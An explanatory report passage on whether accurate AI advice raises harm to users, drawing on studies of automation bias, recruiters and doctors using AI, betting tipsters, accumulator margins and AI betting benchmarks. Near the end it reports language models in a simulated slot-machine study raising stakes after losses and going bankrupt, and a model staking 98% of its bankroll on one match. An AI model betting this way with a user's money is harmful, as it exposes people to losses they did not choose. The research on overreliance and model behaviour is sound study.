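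Early research on advice from computers seemed to produce conflicting results. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it afterwards, even if they had seen it do better than a human. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and called this *algorithm appreciation*.

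Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's generally had not. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

People seem to give advice from language models about as much weight as advice from humans. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. Someone who asks two chatbots about the same match may therefore rely on AI more than someone who asks one.

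People can also prefer AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of £97 to give to charity after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. When asked to make the decision itself, the model gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts, so testing it alone would have been a poor guide to its effect on people. A bettor like Martin, who asks for tips because he doesn't know who will win, might be easier to influence than these donors, since people often know how generous they want to be.

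The way a model presents its answers can also change how much people rely on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though those answers were no more accurate.

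Expressions of doubt can reduce this confidence, but some have the opposite effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more when the display marked uncertainty on individual tokens (words or pieces of words), but they did not get better at finding its errors. Perhaps they assumed they could trust the unmarked words. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, which is closer to what a bettor needs before choosing a stake.

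The evidence about fluency is less direct. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read, which suggests that people can mistake ease of reading for truth. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites studies in which language models improved the grammar and fluency of people's writing but may have made it shallower or less original. Those studies did not measure reliance. Still, a chatbot's fluency is a poor sign of knowledge, because it can write just as smoothly about a team when it has the line-up wrong.

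Efforts to help people tell good AI advice from bad have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that changing the system or the task made people's reliance on AI more appropriate in seven and less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six.

### Do accurate advisers win more followers?

Bettors can recognise a poor chatbot when it tells them to bet on an injured striker, but not when its tip loses, because good tips often lose too. Self-medication has a similar problem, since most colds clear up by themselves and a worthless remedy will seem to work nearly every time.

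More accurate advisers have winning runs more often, which could support the view that accuracy raises harm. But a small difference in skill makes only a small difference in how often those runs happen. The table assumes bets at even odds.

| Share of tips that win | First four tips all win | Four wins in a row at some point in 20 tips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 48% |
| 55% | 9% | 60% |
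| 60% | 13% | 72% |

If one adviser in ten is right 55% of the time and the rest guess, only 14% of the advisers whose first four tips all win have any skill.

The buying rates from the first coin-flip experiment give a rough estimate of how many followers each adviser would attract. Suppose 43% of people use an adviser after four correct tips, 17% after four wrong ones and 3% after a mixed record. Of 1,000 people who watch a guesser's first four tips, about 64 would use the fifth. If the adviser is right 55% of the time, about 72 would, or 13% more.

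By the break-even rule, a 13% rise in exposure outweighs the benefit of better tips only if harm per pound staked falls by less than about 12%. It falls much further here, because at decimal odds of 1.9 a guesser's followers lose 5p per pound on average, while the better adviser's followers gain 4.5p. Real bettors may not behave like these students, and the calculation leaves out any difference in how much each follower stakes. But if people judge advisers on a few results, worthless advice attracts nearly as many followers as good advice and loses them more money.

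The reply is more convincing over a long period. In the first coin-flip experiment, students who bought a prediction and lost were less likely to buy again. If people kept careful records, guessers would eventually lose their followers and accurate advisers would keep theirs. But this takes a long time when the difference in skill is small. A guesser gets 55 or more out of 100 even-odds tips right about 18% of the time. Over 400 tips, the chance of getting at least 55% right falls below 3%, but someone who follows one tip every Saturday would need nearly eight years to see that many. Dropping an adviser after one bad result doesn't solve the problem, because even an adviser who is right 55% of the time gets at least one of the first two tips wrong 70% of the time.

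Trust can follow accuracy much more closely when advisers differ widely in accuracy and people can check their answers. An adviser who is right 95% of the time gets ten answers in a row right about 60% of the time, while someone guessing on yes-or-no questions does so about once in a thousand attempts. A user who has found a chatbot reliable on easily checked questions, such as those about spreadsheets and train times, may also trust its betting tips, though it would take years of results to show whether that trust was justified.

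## Do people stop checking an adviser that is usually right?

A bettor whose chatbot has given the right line-up ten weeks in a row has little reason to check the eleventh. If he stops checking, he won't notice when it gets one wrong, and he could make more mistakes than he would with a mediocre chatbot that he still checked.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it leads to in clinical work. People make a *commission error* when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an *omission error* when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Martin makes a commission error if he hears on the radio that a team's striker is injured but still backs the team because the chatbot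 says the striker is fit. Someone makes an omission error by taking a cold remedy with paracetamol tablets because the chatbot never mentioned that the remedy also contains paracetamol. Omission errors are harder to guard against, since a user can look up a claim but may not know that a warning is missing.

### Gauges and a reliable alarm

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond, which they knew was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, these students caught it about 59% of the time, while students with only the gauges caught the same events about 97% of the time. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them. These percentages cover only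 the events that the aid missed, so they don't show whether the aid helped overall.

A related problem is monitoring an automated system too little, which researchers call *complacency*. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice doesn't eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias.

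### When it pays to stop checking

Suppose that a user who checks the advice is right 95% of the time, and that he would give up as much as 15 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the effort of checking. Checking is then worth 95 − 15 = 80 points to him. If his adviser is right 75% of the time, following it without checking is worth only 75 points, so he checks and is right 95% of the time. If the adviser is right 85% of the time, following it is worth more than checking, so he stops checking and is right only 85% of the time. His errors triple, from 5% to 15%, but he is better off by his own measure, with 85 points instead of 80, as we would expect from Blackwell's theorem.

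Someone who overrated the adviser would be worse off. If he believed that an adviser with 70% accuracy was right 85% of the time, he would stop checking and get 70 points, when checking would have given him 80.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, applies similar reasoning to a recruiter who decides about one candidate at a time. An AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the AI is. Good candidates tend to get high scores, with probability density *a s*^(*a*−1), and bad candidates tend to get low ones, with density *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1). When *a* is 1 the scores are pure noise, and as *a* grows they approach the truth. If a share *p* of all candidates is good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

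P = *p s*^(*a*−1) / [*p s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter can follow the score or find out the truth at a cost *C* of less than one half. He checks only if P lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the risk of a mistake is greater than the cost of checking. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so he checks fewer candidates. He makes mistakes only when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect, because he checks everyone if it is useless and doesn't need to check anyone if it is perfect.

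The table applies these formulas to a case where half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2.

| How often the AI alone is right | Candidates the recruiter checks | How often the recruiter is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
| 94% | 12% | 97.8% |

The recruiter's accuracy falls much less than in the first example because he still checks the candidates he is most unsure about. If checking takes twice as much effort, his accuracy falls to about 82% when the AI is right 68% of the time, but then recovers as the AI improves, so he does better with an AI that is right 85% of the time than with one that is right 75% of the time. The model therefore proves that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, not that any particular improvement will. The danger is greatest when users can't tell which answers are doubtful, as with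 a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

In this model, people who underrate the AI make fewer mistakes because they check more. But as Dell'Acqua notes, this holds only because checking in the model always reveals the truth. In reality, people who distrust an adviser may replace its good answers with their own bad ones.

Another assumption of the model is that users stop checking deliberately. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, find that researchers mostly describe overreliance as unintentional. A user who drifts into trusting everything has not weighed the effort against the risk, and so has not made a choice that others might respect.

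### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. He paid them their usual rates, an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which applicants were good at it.

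He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was. They first reviewed four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which they reviewed without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

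| Group | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The figures for the AI groups are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters. The score out of 10 also reflects confidence, so recruiters lost more points for a wrong answer when they were sure of it.

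The group with the 75% AI did better than the group with the 85% AI on both measures. The difference in the ten-point score is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments), and the difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, although only the gain from the 75% AI is statistically significant. Recruiters with the perfect AI did by far the best, even though they went against its advice about 15% of the time.

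The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than anyone else. But they did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so they may have thought harder about the same information.

The 75% AI's advantage over the 85% AI came mostly from experienced recruiters. The 75% AI raised their scores by 0.29 points and less experienced recruiters' scores by 0.12, while the 85% AI raised each group's scores by only 0.06 or 0.07. This comparison is rough because the less experienced group had just 49 people.

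Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better in the experiment than those with none, although Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they did worse. Jason Collins (2024) quotes Mollick's account in *Human-AI collaboration* and points out that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed it. They were right only 74% of the time, so inattention can't fully explain their errors, and they must also have been overriding good recommendations.

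Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions for the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters read, for example, that the 85% AI had made "a few mistakes" and the 75% AI "some mistakes", which might have changed how carefully they worked. Recruiters also seem to have followed the 75% AI only 53% of the time, which is puzzling because two independent judges who were each right 75% of the time would agree about 63% of the time.

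### Less effort, better answers

A larger experiment found that AI advice reduced effort and still improved results. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid 2,000 Americans to judge whether factual statements were true. For some statements, participants saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. With these estimates, they put in roughly a tenth less effort, measured by time and by how often they looked things up, but their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%.

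In an earlier round with 1,501 people, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split, so they saved effort mostly where checking was least useful. When the AI was confident, they would have done even better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this failure to participants' overconfidence in their own information.

These participants saw a separate probability for each statement, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their AI's overall accuracy. That may explain why the loss of effort did so little damage. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and giving it web search would raise people's accuracy with the AI's help from 74.1% to 83.0%. But the estimate assumes that people would react to a given probability, such as 90%, as they did before. The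 gain would be smaller if they became less careful overall because they knew the model was better.

### Checking one's own bets and doses

The recruiters were judging strangers for a client, with at most $20 of their own at stake. Someone who risks his own rent money or health has more reason to check. In the first example, if mistakes matter twice as much, checking needs to add only 7.5 points of accuracy to justify the effort, so the user keeps checking until his adviser is right more than 87.5% of the time.

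How much people lose by not checking also depends on what checking can tell them. Martin can confirm a line-up or compare prices, but he can't check who will win. If his own judgement adds nothing to a tip, he is no worse off for not using it. Doses fit Dell'Acqua's model better, because the leaflet in the packet or a pharmacist can often settle the question in a minute. A person who stops reading leaflets because the chatbot has always been right gives up an easy and reliable safeguard.

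Ordinary users may also find it harder than professionals to resist a wrong answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt the explanation. Both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming a view. People who ask a chatbot how many tablets to take usually have no view beforehand.

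The biggest difference is that every recruiter had 44 applications to review, whereas a bettor chooses how many bets to place. If he stops checking the advice, he can use the time he saves to place more bets. At the speeds Dell'Acqua measured, a recruiter with the 85% AI could review about 60% more applications in an hour than one with the 75% AI, and would make about two-thirds more mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives and halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

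### Doctors shown wrong advice

Trials with doctors show how much damage wrong advice can do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

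About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors with flawed advice lost about 28 points on each. The training did not protect them, and neither did the high error rate, which might have been expected to make them wary.

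This trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Neither study varied how often the AI was right, so neither tests whether people stop checking an adviser that is usually right. But people may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that inspectors disproportionately miss rare faults, so even people who keep checking may overlook more of them. It also describes a theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that employers must pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate, but people checking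 their own bets have no employer to pay them more.

Doctors do not always defer to AI, and sometimes ignore AI that could have helped them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. If the doctors had been copying its assessments, their notes should have looked different.

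### Is a more accurate AI ever worse than none?

While the AI was available, none of these experiments found that people with a more accurate AI made worse decisions than people with no AI. The group with the 85% AI, which was the most likely to do worse, did slightly better than the group without AI. A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and also found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people working alone. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

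An AI's wrong answers often do limited damage, because people tend to struggle with the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions, of which the AI got 46 right. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and made no clear difference on the others. People often adopted its wrong answers, but they would probably have got many of those questions wrong anyway.

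Teams can do worse when AI leads the work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by it, but no better than teams without AI.

In medical screening, the benefits can be large. Sánchez reports that AI support in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. In a colonoscopy trial, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the doctors were paying less attention, any resulting loss in detection was smaller than the gain from the AI.

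### When the AI is gone

People can still end up worse off later if they lose skills that they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The best evidence comes from schools. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Pupils who used ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, which they took without AI. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

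The pupils became dependent on the unrestricted model even though it gave the right answer only about half the time, so the result is poor evidence that accuracy itself is the problem. They might have copied even more from a more accurate model, or they might have learned more from it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot was very accurate, and the researchers had removed beforehand the items it misclassified. Participants did 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on the new items they judged alone was 15.3% lower than at the start.

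That decline may not be a lasting loss of skill, because participants also judged items alone before each chatbot session, and Rani and colleagues found no significant change in the accuracy of those judgments. People may have been tired, or may have stopped trying for a while after relying on the chatbot. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how accuracy would have changed without it.

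Sánchez reports one study of doctors in which the share of colonoscopies done without AI that found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, after AI became routine. But the study only compared results before and after, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also have contributed. Sánchez concludes that the research has not established how large or lasting such losses are. Dell'Acqua's experiment can't help much with this, since it lasted about an hour for each recruiter and the effects on accuracy were much the same in both halves of the main task.

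Losing the skill of picking does little harm to a bettor whose own picks were never any good. He is harmed more if he loses the habit of working out what he can afford, as is someone treating himself who loses the habit of reading labels. Lost skill also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose the user in the first example gets so out of practice that checking makes him right only 88% of the time. Checking is then worth 73 points to him, less than following even the 75% adviser, so he stops checking that adviser and is wrong 25% of the time instead of the earlier 5%.

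## Do betting tips, accurate or not, leave bettors worse off?

People followed tipsters long before chatbots existed, so tipsters' records are some of the best evidence of what it costs to bet on someone else's advice. Most of those records are bad, but much of the losses seems to come from the kind of bet tipsters recommend rather than from their picks.

### Three Nigerian influencers

*The Statistical Profitability of Social Media Sports Betting Influencers* (Makinde, Onasanya and Adelakun, 2026) tracked three Nigerians who post tips on X and Telegram and have about 4.7 million followers between them. Tipsters tend to publicise their winning bets, so their own accounts of their results are unreliable. The researchers downloaded each influencer's Telegram history, kept only the bets posted before the event, and looked each one up on the bookmaker Stake.com, where anyone with the link can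 see the stake, odds and payout. They ended up with 5,467 bets from July 2023 to August 2025, worth about $4.8 million.

Only 10.39% of the bets won. The influencers lost 25.24% of the money they staked. A follower who put the same amount on every tip would have lost 38.27%, presumably because the influencers staked less on the bets with the longest odds. All three influencers lost money, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Makinde and colleagues also tried three staking plans that put less money on bets at longer odds. All three reduced the loss, but none made a profit.

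Bets at odds below 10 lost about 10% of stakes, and bets at odds above 100 lost 74%. This breakdown is only a rough guide because the published figures conflict: the reported median odds are 265, yet about three-quarters of the bets reportedly had odds of 100 or less. Long odds also make the follower's result imprecise, since one more winner at odds of 1,000 would have cut his loss by 18 percentage points.

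An earlier study by Scott Houghton and Mark Moss (2023) supports this. According to Makinde and colleagues' summary, only about 20% of the "expert" picks promoted on Twitter won, and simulated followers lost an average of 12 to 20% of their money. The accounts publicised roughly 20% of their wins but acknowledged fewer than 2% of their losses. At those rates, an account that posts 100 picks will later mention about four of its 20 wins and fewer than two of its 80 losses. A follower who sees only these later posts would think the tipster wins at least 70% of the time.

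Neither study followed actual bettors. They show what copying the tips would have cost someone, but not how many people copied them or what those people would have bet on otherwise.

### How an accumulator multiplies the margin

Odds of 265 usually mean an *accumulator*, a single bet on several results, called legs, that pays only if every leg wins. The bookmaker multiplies the odds of the legs together, which also multiplies its margin.

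Makinde and colleagues give Stake.com's average payout as 93.21%, close to the average for eight bookmakers that operate in Nigeria. A bettor who picks single matches at random therefore loses about 6.8% of his stakes on average. If a team has a 50% chance of winning, fair odds would be 2, and Stake.com would offer about 1.864. An accumulator on five such teams wins once in 32 attempts on average and pays 1.864 to the fifth power, or about 22.5 times the stake. The average return on £1 is 22.5/32, or 70p, so the bettor loses 30% on average even though there is nothing wrong with his picks.

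The table extends this to other accumulators. The last column is for better picks, which recover half the margin on each leg. All figures assume that the legs are independent and carry the same margin.

| Legs | How often 50% picks all win | Average loss, random picks | Average loss, better picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 30% | 16% |
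| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 76% | 50% |

Random picks in seven-leg accumulators would lose about 39%, almost exactly what the flat-stake follower lost. Seven legs at odds of 2.2 each also give combined odds of about 250, close to the reported median. The number of legs per bet was not reported, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the influencers may have picked no worse than chance. In that case, the type of bet would explain nearly all of the loss.

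Accurate tips can therefore cost a bettor more even if his total stake stays the same. Suppose Martin usually backs single teams roughly at random and loses 6.8p per pound staked. A chatbot gives him five better picks, and he combines them into one accumulator because the potential win is more exciting. He now loses 16p per pound, although a test that graded the chatbot's picks one at a time would show an improvement.

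### Who gets paid when followers bet

Many influencers do not sell their tips. They work as *affiliates*, which means that a bookmaker pays them for the customers they send. Stake.com's published formula for sports betting is

commission = (0.03 × amount wagered / 2) × commission rate

where 0.03 is the bookmaker's assumed advantage and the standard commission rate is 10%. The affiliate gets $1.50 for every $1,000 that followers stake, whether they win or lose.

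Makinde and colleagues suggest that this income, rather than successful betting, may help pay for the cars and houses the influencers show off. The three lost about $1.2 million on the tracked bets. They would have earned that back at the standard rate only if their followers had staked about $800 million, or roughly $170 each. That seems high for an audience that must include many people who never bet, but popular influencers may negotiate better rates.

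An affiliate paid by betting volume can earn more from better tips. Suppose a follower deposits $100 and keeps betting, winnings included, until it is gone. If he loses 38% of stakes on the tips, he stakes about $260 in total and the affiliate earns 39 cents. If he loses 6.8%, the money lasts longer, so he stakes about $1,470 and the affiliate earns $2.21. The follower loses $100 either way. Under the break-even rule, this is an offset of 100%, because his exposure grew by the same factor as harm per unit fell. The better tips do let him bet for longer, which he may value.

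Some bookmakers pay affiliates a share of what their customers lose, or a fixed fee for each new customer. An affiliate paid a share of losses earns nothing from followers who win. One paid a fixed fee needs tips that persuade people to open an account, and a screenshot of a huge winning accumulator does that no matter how many other tips lost. An AI developer that took commission on bets placed through its chatbot's links would face the same incentives.

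### Tips that did beat the odds

Some tips contain information that the odds lack. Brown and Reade (2018), in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, studied Oddsportal, a website where amateurs post tips. The site ranks users by the return their tips would have made, but offers no prizes. They collected 1.79 million tips from 4,995 randomly chosen users between 2012 and 2017, then looked at bets on the first-listed outcome, such as a home win.

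When most tipsters on an event backed an outcome, it happened about 1.6 percentage points more often than the odds alone implied. The table shows the average return from different ways of betting.

| Bets | Number | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All bets | 310,127 | −2.28% |
| A majority of tipsters agreed | 142,875 | +0.01% |
| A majority agreed, more than one tip | 68,339 | +1.32% |
| A majority of experienced tipsters agreed | 74,013 | +0.82% |
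| A majority of tipsters with better records agreed | 74,028 | +1.12% |

The last two rows also cover only events with more than one tip. With 68,339 bets, the 1.32% profit is unlikely to be luck. But selecting tipsters by experience or past results didn't improve on using the whole crowd. Brown and Reade suggest that individual tipsters ignore public information and make large errors, which cancel out in the average.

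At a profit of 1.32%, someone who had put £10 on each of the 68,339 bets would have made about £9,000 in five years, or £5 a day for placing 38 bets a day. That profit also depends on the bookmaker taking only a small margin. Following the crowd improved returns by about 3.6 percentage points over betting on everything. At a bookmaker that keeps 6.8%, the same improvement would still leave a loss of about 3%.

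Bookmakers can also stop dealing with customers who win. Brown and Reade calculated returns from average odds partly because a bookmaker whose odds are out of line with the others may refuse a large stake, or cancel the bet if it decides the odds were unreasonable. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* describes five months of profitable betting with the researchers' own money, in which they bet whenever one bookmaker's odds were well above the average of the others. Bookmakers then began to limit their stakes. Betting exchanges, where customers bet against each other, have less reason to exclude winners, but they charge commission.

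These limits make the harms uneven. Bookmakers may restrict a skilled customer to a few pounds a bet, but they have no commercial reason to restrict one who wrongly believes he is skilled.

### How well AI models bet

*KellyBench*, one of the two 2026 betting tests in which no model reliably beat the odds, is named after the Kelly criterion for choosing stakes. It gave each model a bankroll of £100,000 (after rescaling), decades of match data and bookmakers' odds with a margin of about 5.3%. Each model had to build its own forecasting system and place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays, though the bet could be as small as a penny. The results are averages of five runs per model.

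| Model | Average change in bankroll | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. On the bets they placed, the models' probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers', and bad staking often made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but in seven runs the model wrote code for it and never used that code when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. The most sensible betting was in a GPT-5.4 run, where the model found that it couldn't beat the market and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season.

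People did somewhat better than the AI models. A specialist with two years' experience of football models, given a week, made 5.1%, although from only 39 bets and with a 38% chance of a loss by his own model's estimate. A researcher with no betting background lost 4.3%. The AI models lost money even though their training data probably included the results, since the test covered one season that had finished before their training ended.

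*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* avoided that problem by collecting forecasts about a day before each of the 104 matches. Each model could search the web and stake up to $100 of imaginary money per match. The *Brier score* measures the squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. Returns here are a share of the money staked, so they are hard to compare with the changes in bankroll above.

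| Forecaster | Brier score | Total staked | Return on stakes | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% |
| Market odds, with $100 on every favourite | 0.4688 | $10,400 | +10.0% | 0% |

Claude narrowly had the best Brier score of the four models but lost the largest share of its stakes, while Gemini had the worst score and made a profit. So a model can forecast well and still give bad tips. This can happen because a bettor looking for value backs outcomes that he thinks are more likely than the market does. Some of these are real opportunities, but if the market's estimates are usually more accurate than his, most are his own mistakes. In *KellyBench*, one run of GLM-5 found an apparent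 opportunity in Luton's matches, then traced it to having no Premier League data on the club.

The profits are weak evidence of skill. Favourites won more often at this World Cup than their odds implied, and the models that backed them did well. Betting $100 on every favourite earned $1,041, more than any model made, but mainly because the total staked was larger. The rate of return was 10%, about the same as Grok's, and over only 104 matches that could easily be luck.

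The models differed much more in how much they staked than in which results they expected. All four named the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, but Gemini staked nearly six times as much as GPT-5.5. If users copy the stakes as well as the picks, their choice of chatbot could affect how much money they risk more than how often the picks are right.

In other tests at the same tournament, models came closer to the market. Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, had versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro predict exact scores in the last 56 matches without using betting odds. One version, which searched mainly for news about injuries, line-ups and tactics, had the right score among its three likeliest in 23 matches, the same number as the market, but its first choice was right in only seven, compared with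 the market's 11. They also describe a test in which six leading models did about as well as backing the favourite, and another, *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), in which the best of 13 systems slightly beat the market at predicting results and scores. A small gain in accuracy may not cover a bookmaker's margin.

Pooling forecasts worked for the amateurs on Oddsportal but not for Gemini. Varghese and colleagues had one version of the model combine the predictions of two others, which did no better than the news version alone. The two had agreed on at least two of their three scores in 50 of the 56 matches, so there was little individual error to cancel out. A bettor who gets the same pick from a second chatbot may take it as confirmation, even though it adds little independent evidence.

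Even if one of the stronger models released since then can beat the odds, it would struggle to help many users profit. If thousands of people backed the same team on its advice, bookmakers would cut the odds, and those who bet late would no longer have an edge. Users with small accounts might profit for a while from obscure matches, where odds are less accurate, though bookmakers set lower betting limits on those matches.

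### Models that raise their bets after losing

A user may also ask a chatbot how much to stake, or let an AI agent place the bets. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested how six older and mostly small models handle stakes: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each model started with $100 and played a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, an average loss of 10% per bet. The model could stop at any time, and the best choice was to stop immediately.

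The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3% of games when every bet had to be $10, and in 5 to 72%, depending on the model, when they could choose any stake from $5 to $100. When they chose their own stakes, they raised the share of their money at risk by an average of 58% after a loss. With fixed bets, the share rose by only 10%, because the same $10 is a larger part of a smaller balance.

Larger bets do not fully explain the bankruptcies. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave Llama increasing freedom over its stakes. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when every stake was set at $70, in 5% when it chose one stake at the start and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round, with the same $70 limit. Part of the difference arose because Llama often declined to play when the stake was fixed, but most of the danger came from being able to change the stake after a loss, which is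 also when human gamblers chase their losses.

Asking the models to set themselves a target also increased bankruptcies, from about 19% to 36% in a second game where the choices were three losing gambles and a safe exit. The models often raised the target as they played. A user who tells an agent to "turn £50 into £200" gives it much the same instruction. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the harm from letting them choose their own stakes.

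The experiment doesn't show how people react to advice, and newer models may behave differently. In one *KellyBench* run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount in response to a series of losses. But Kimi's bet on Burnley shows that more recent models can still make serious staking mistakes.

### What winning does to bettors

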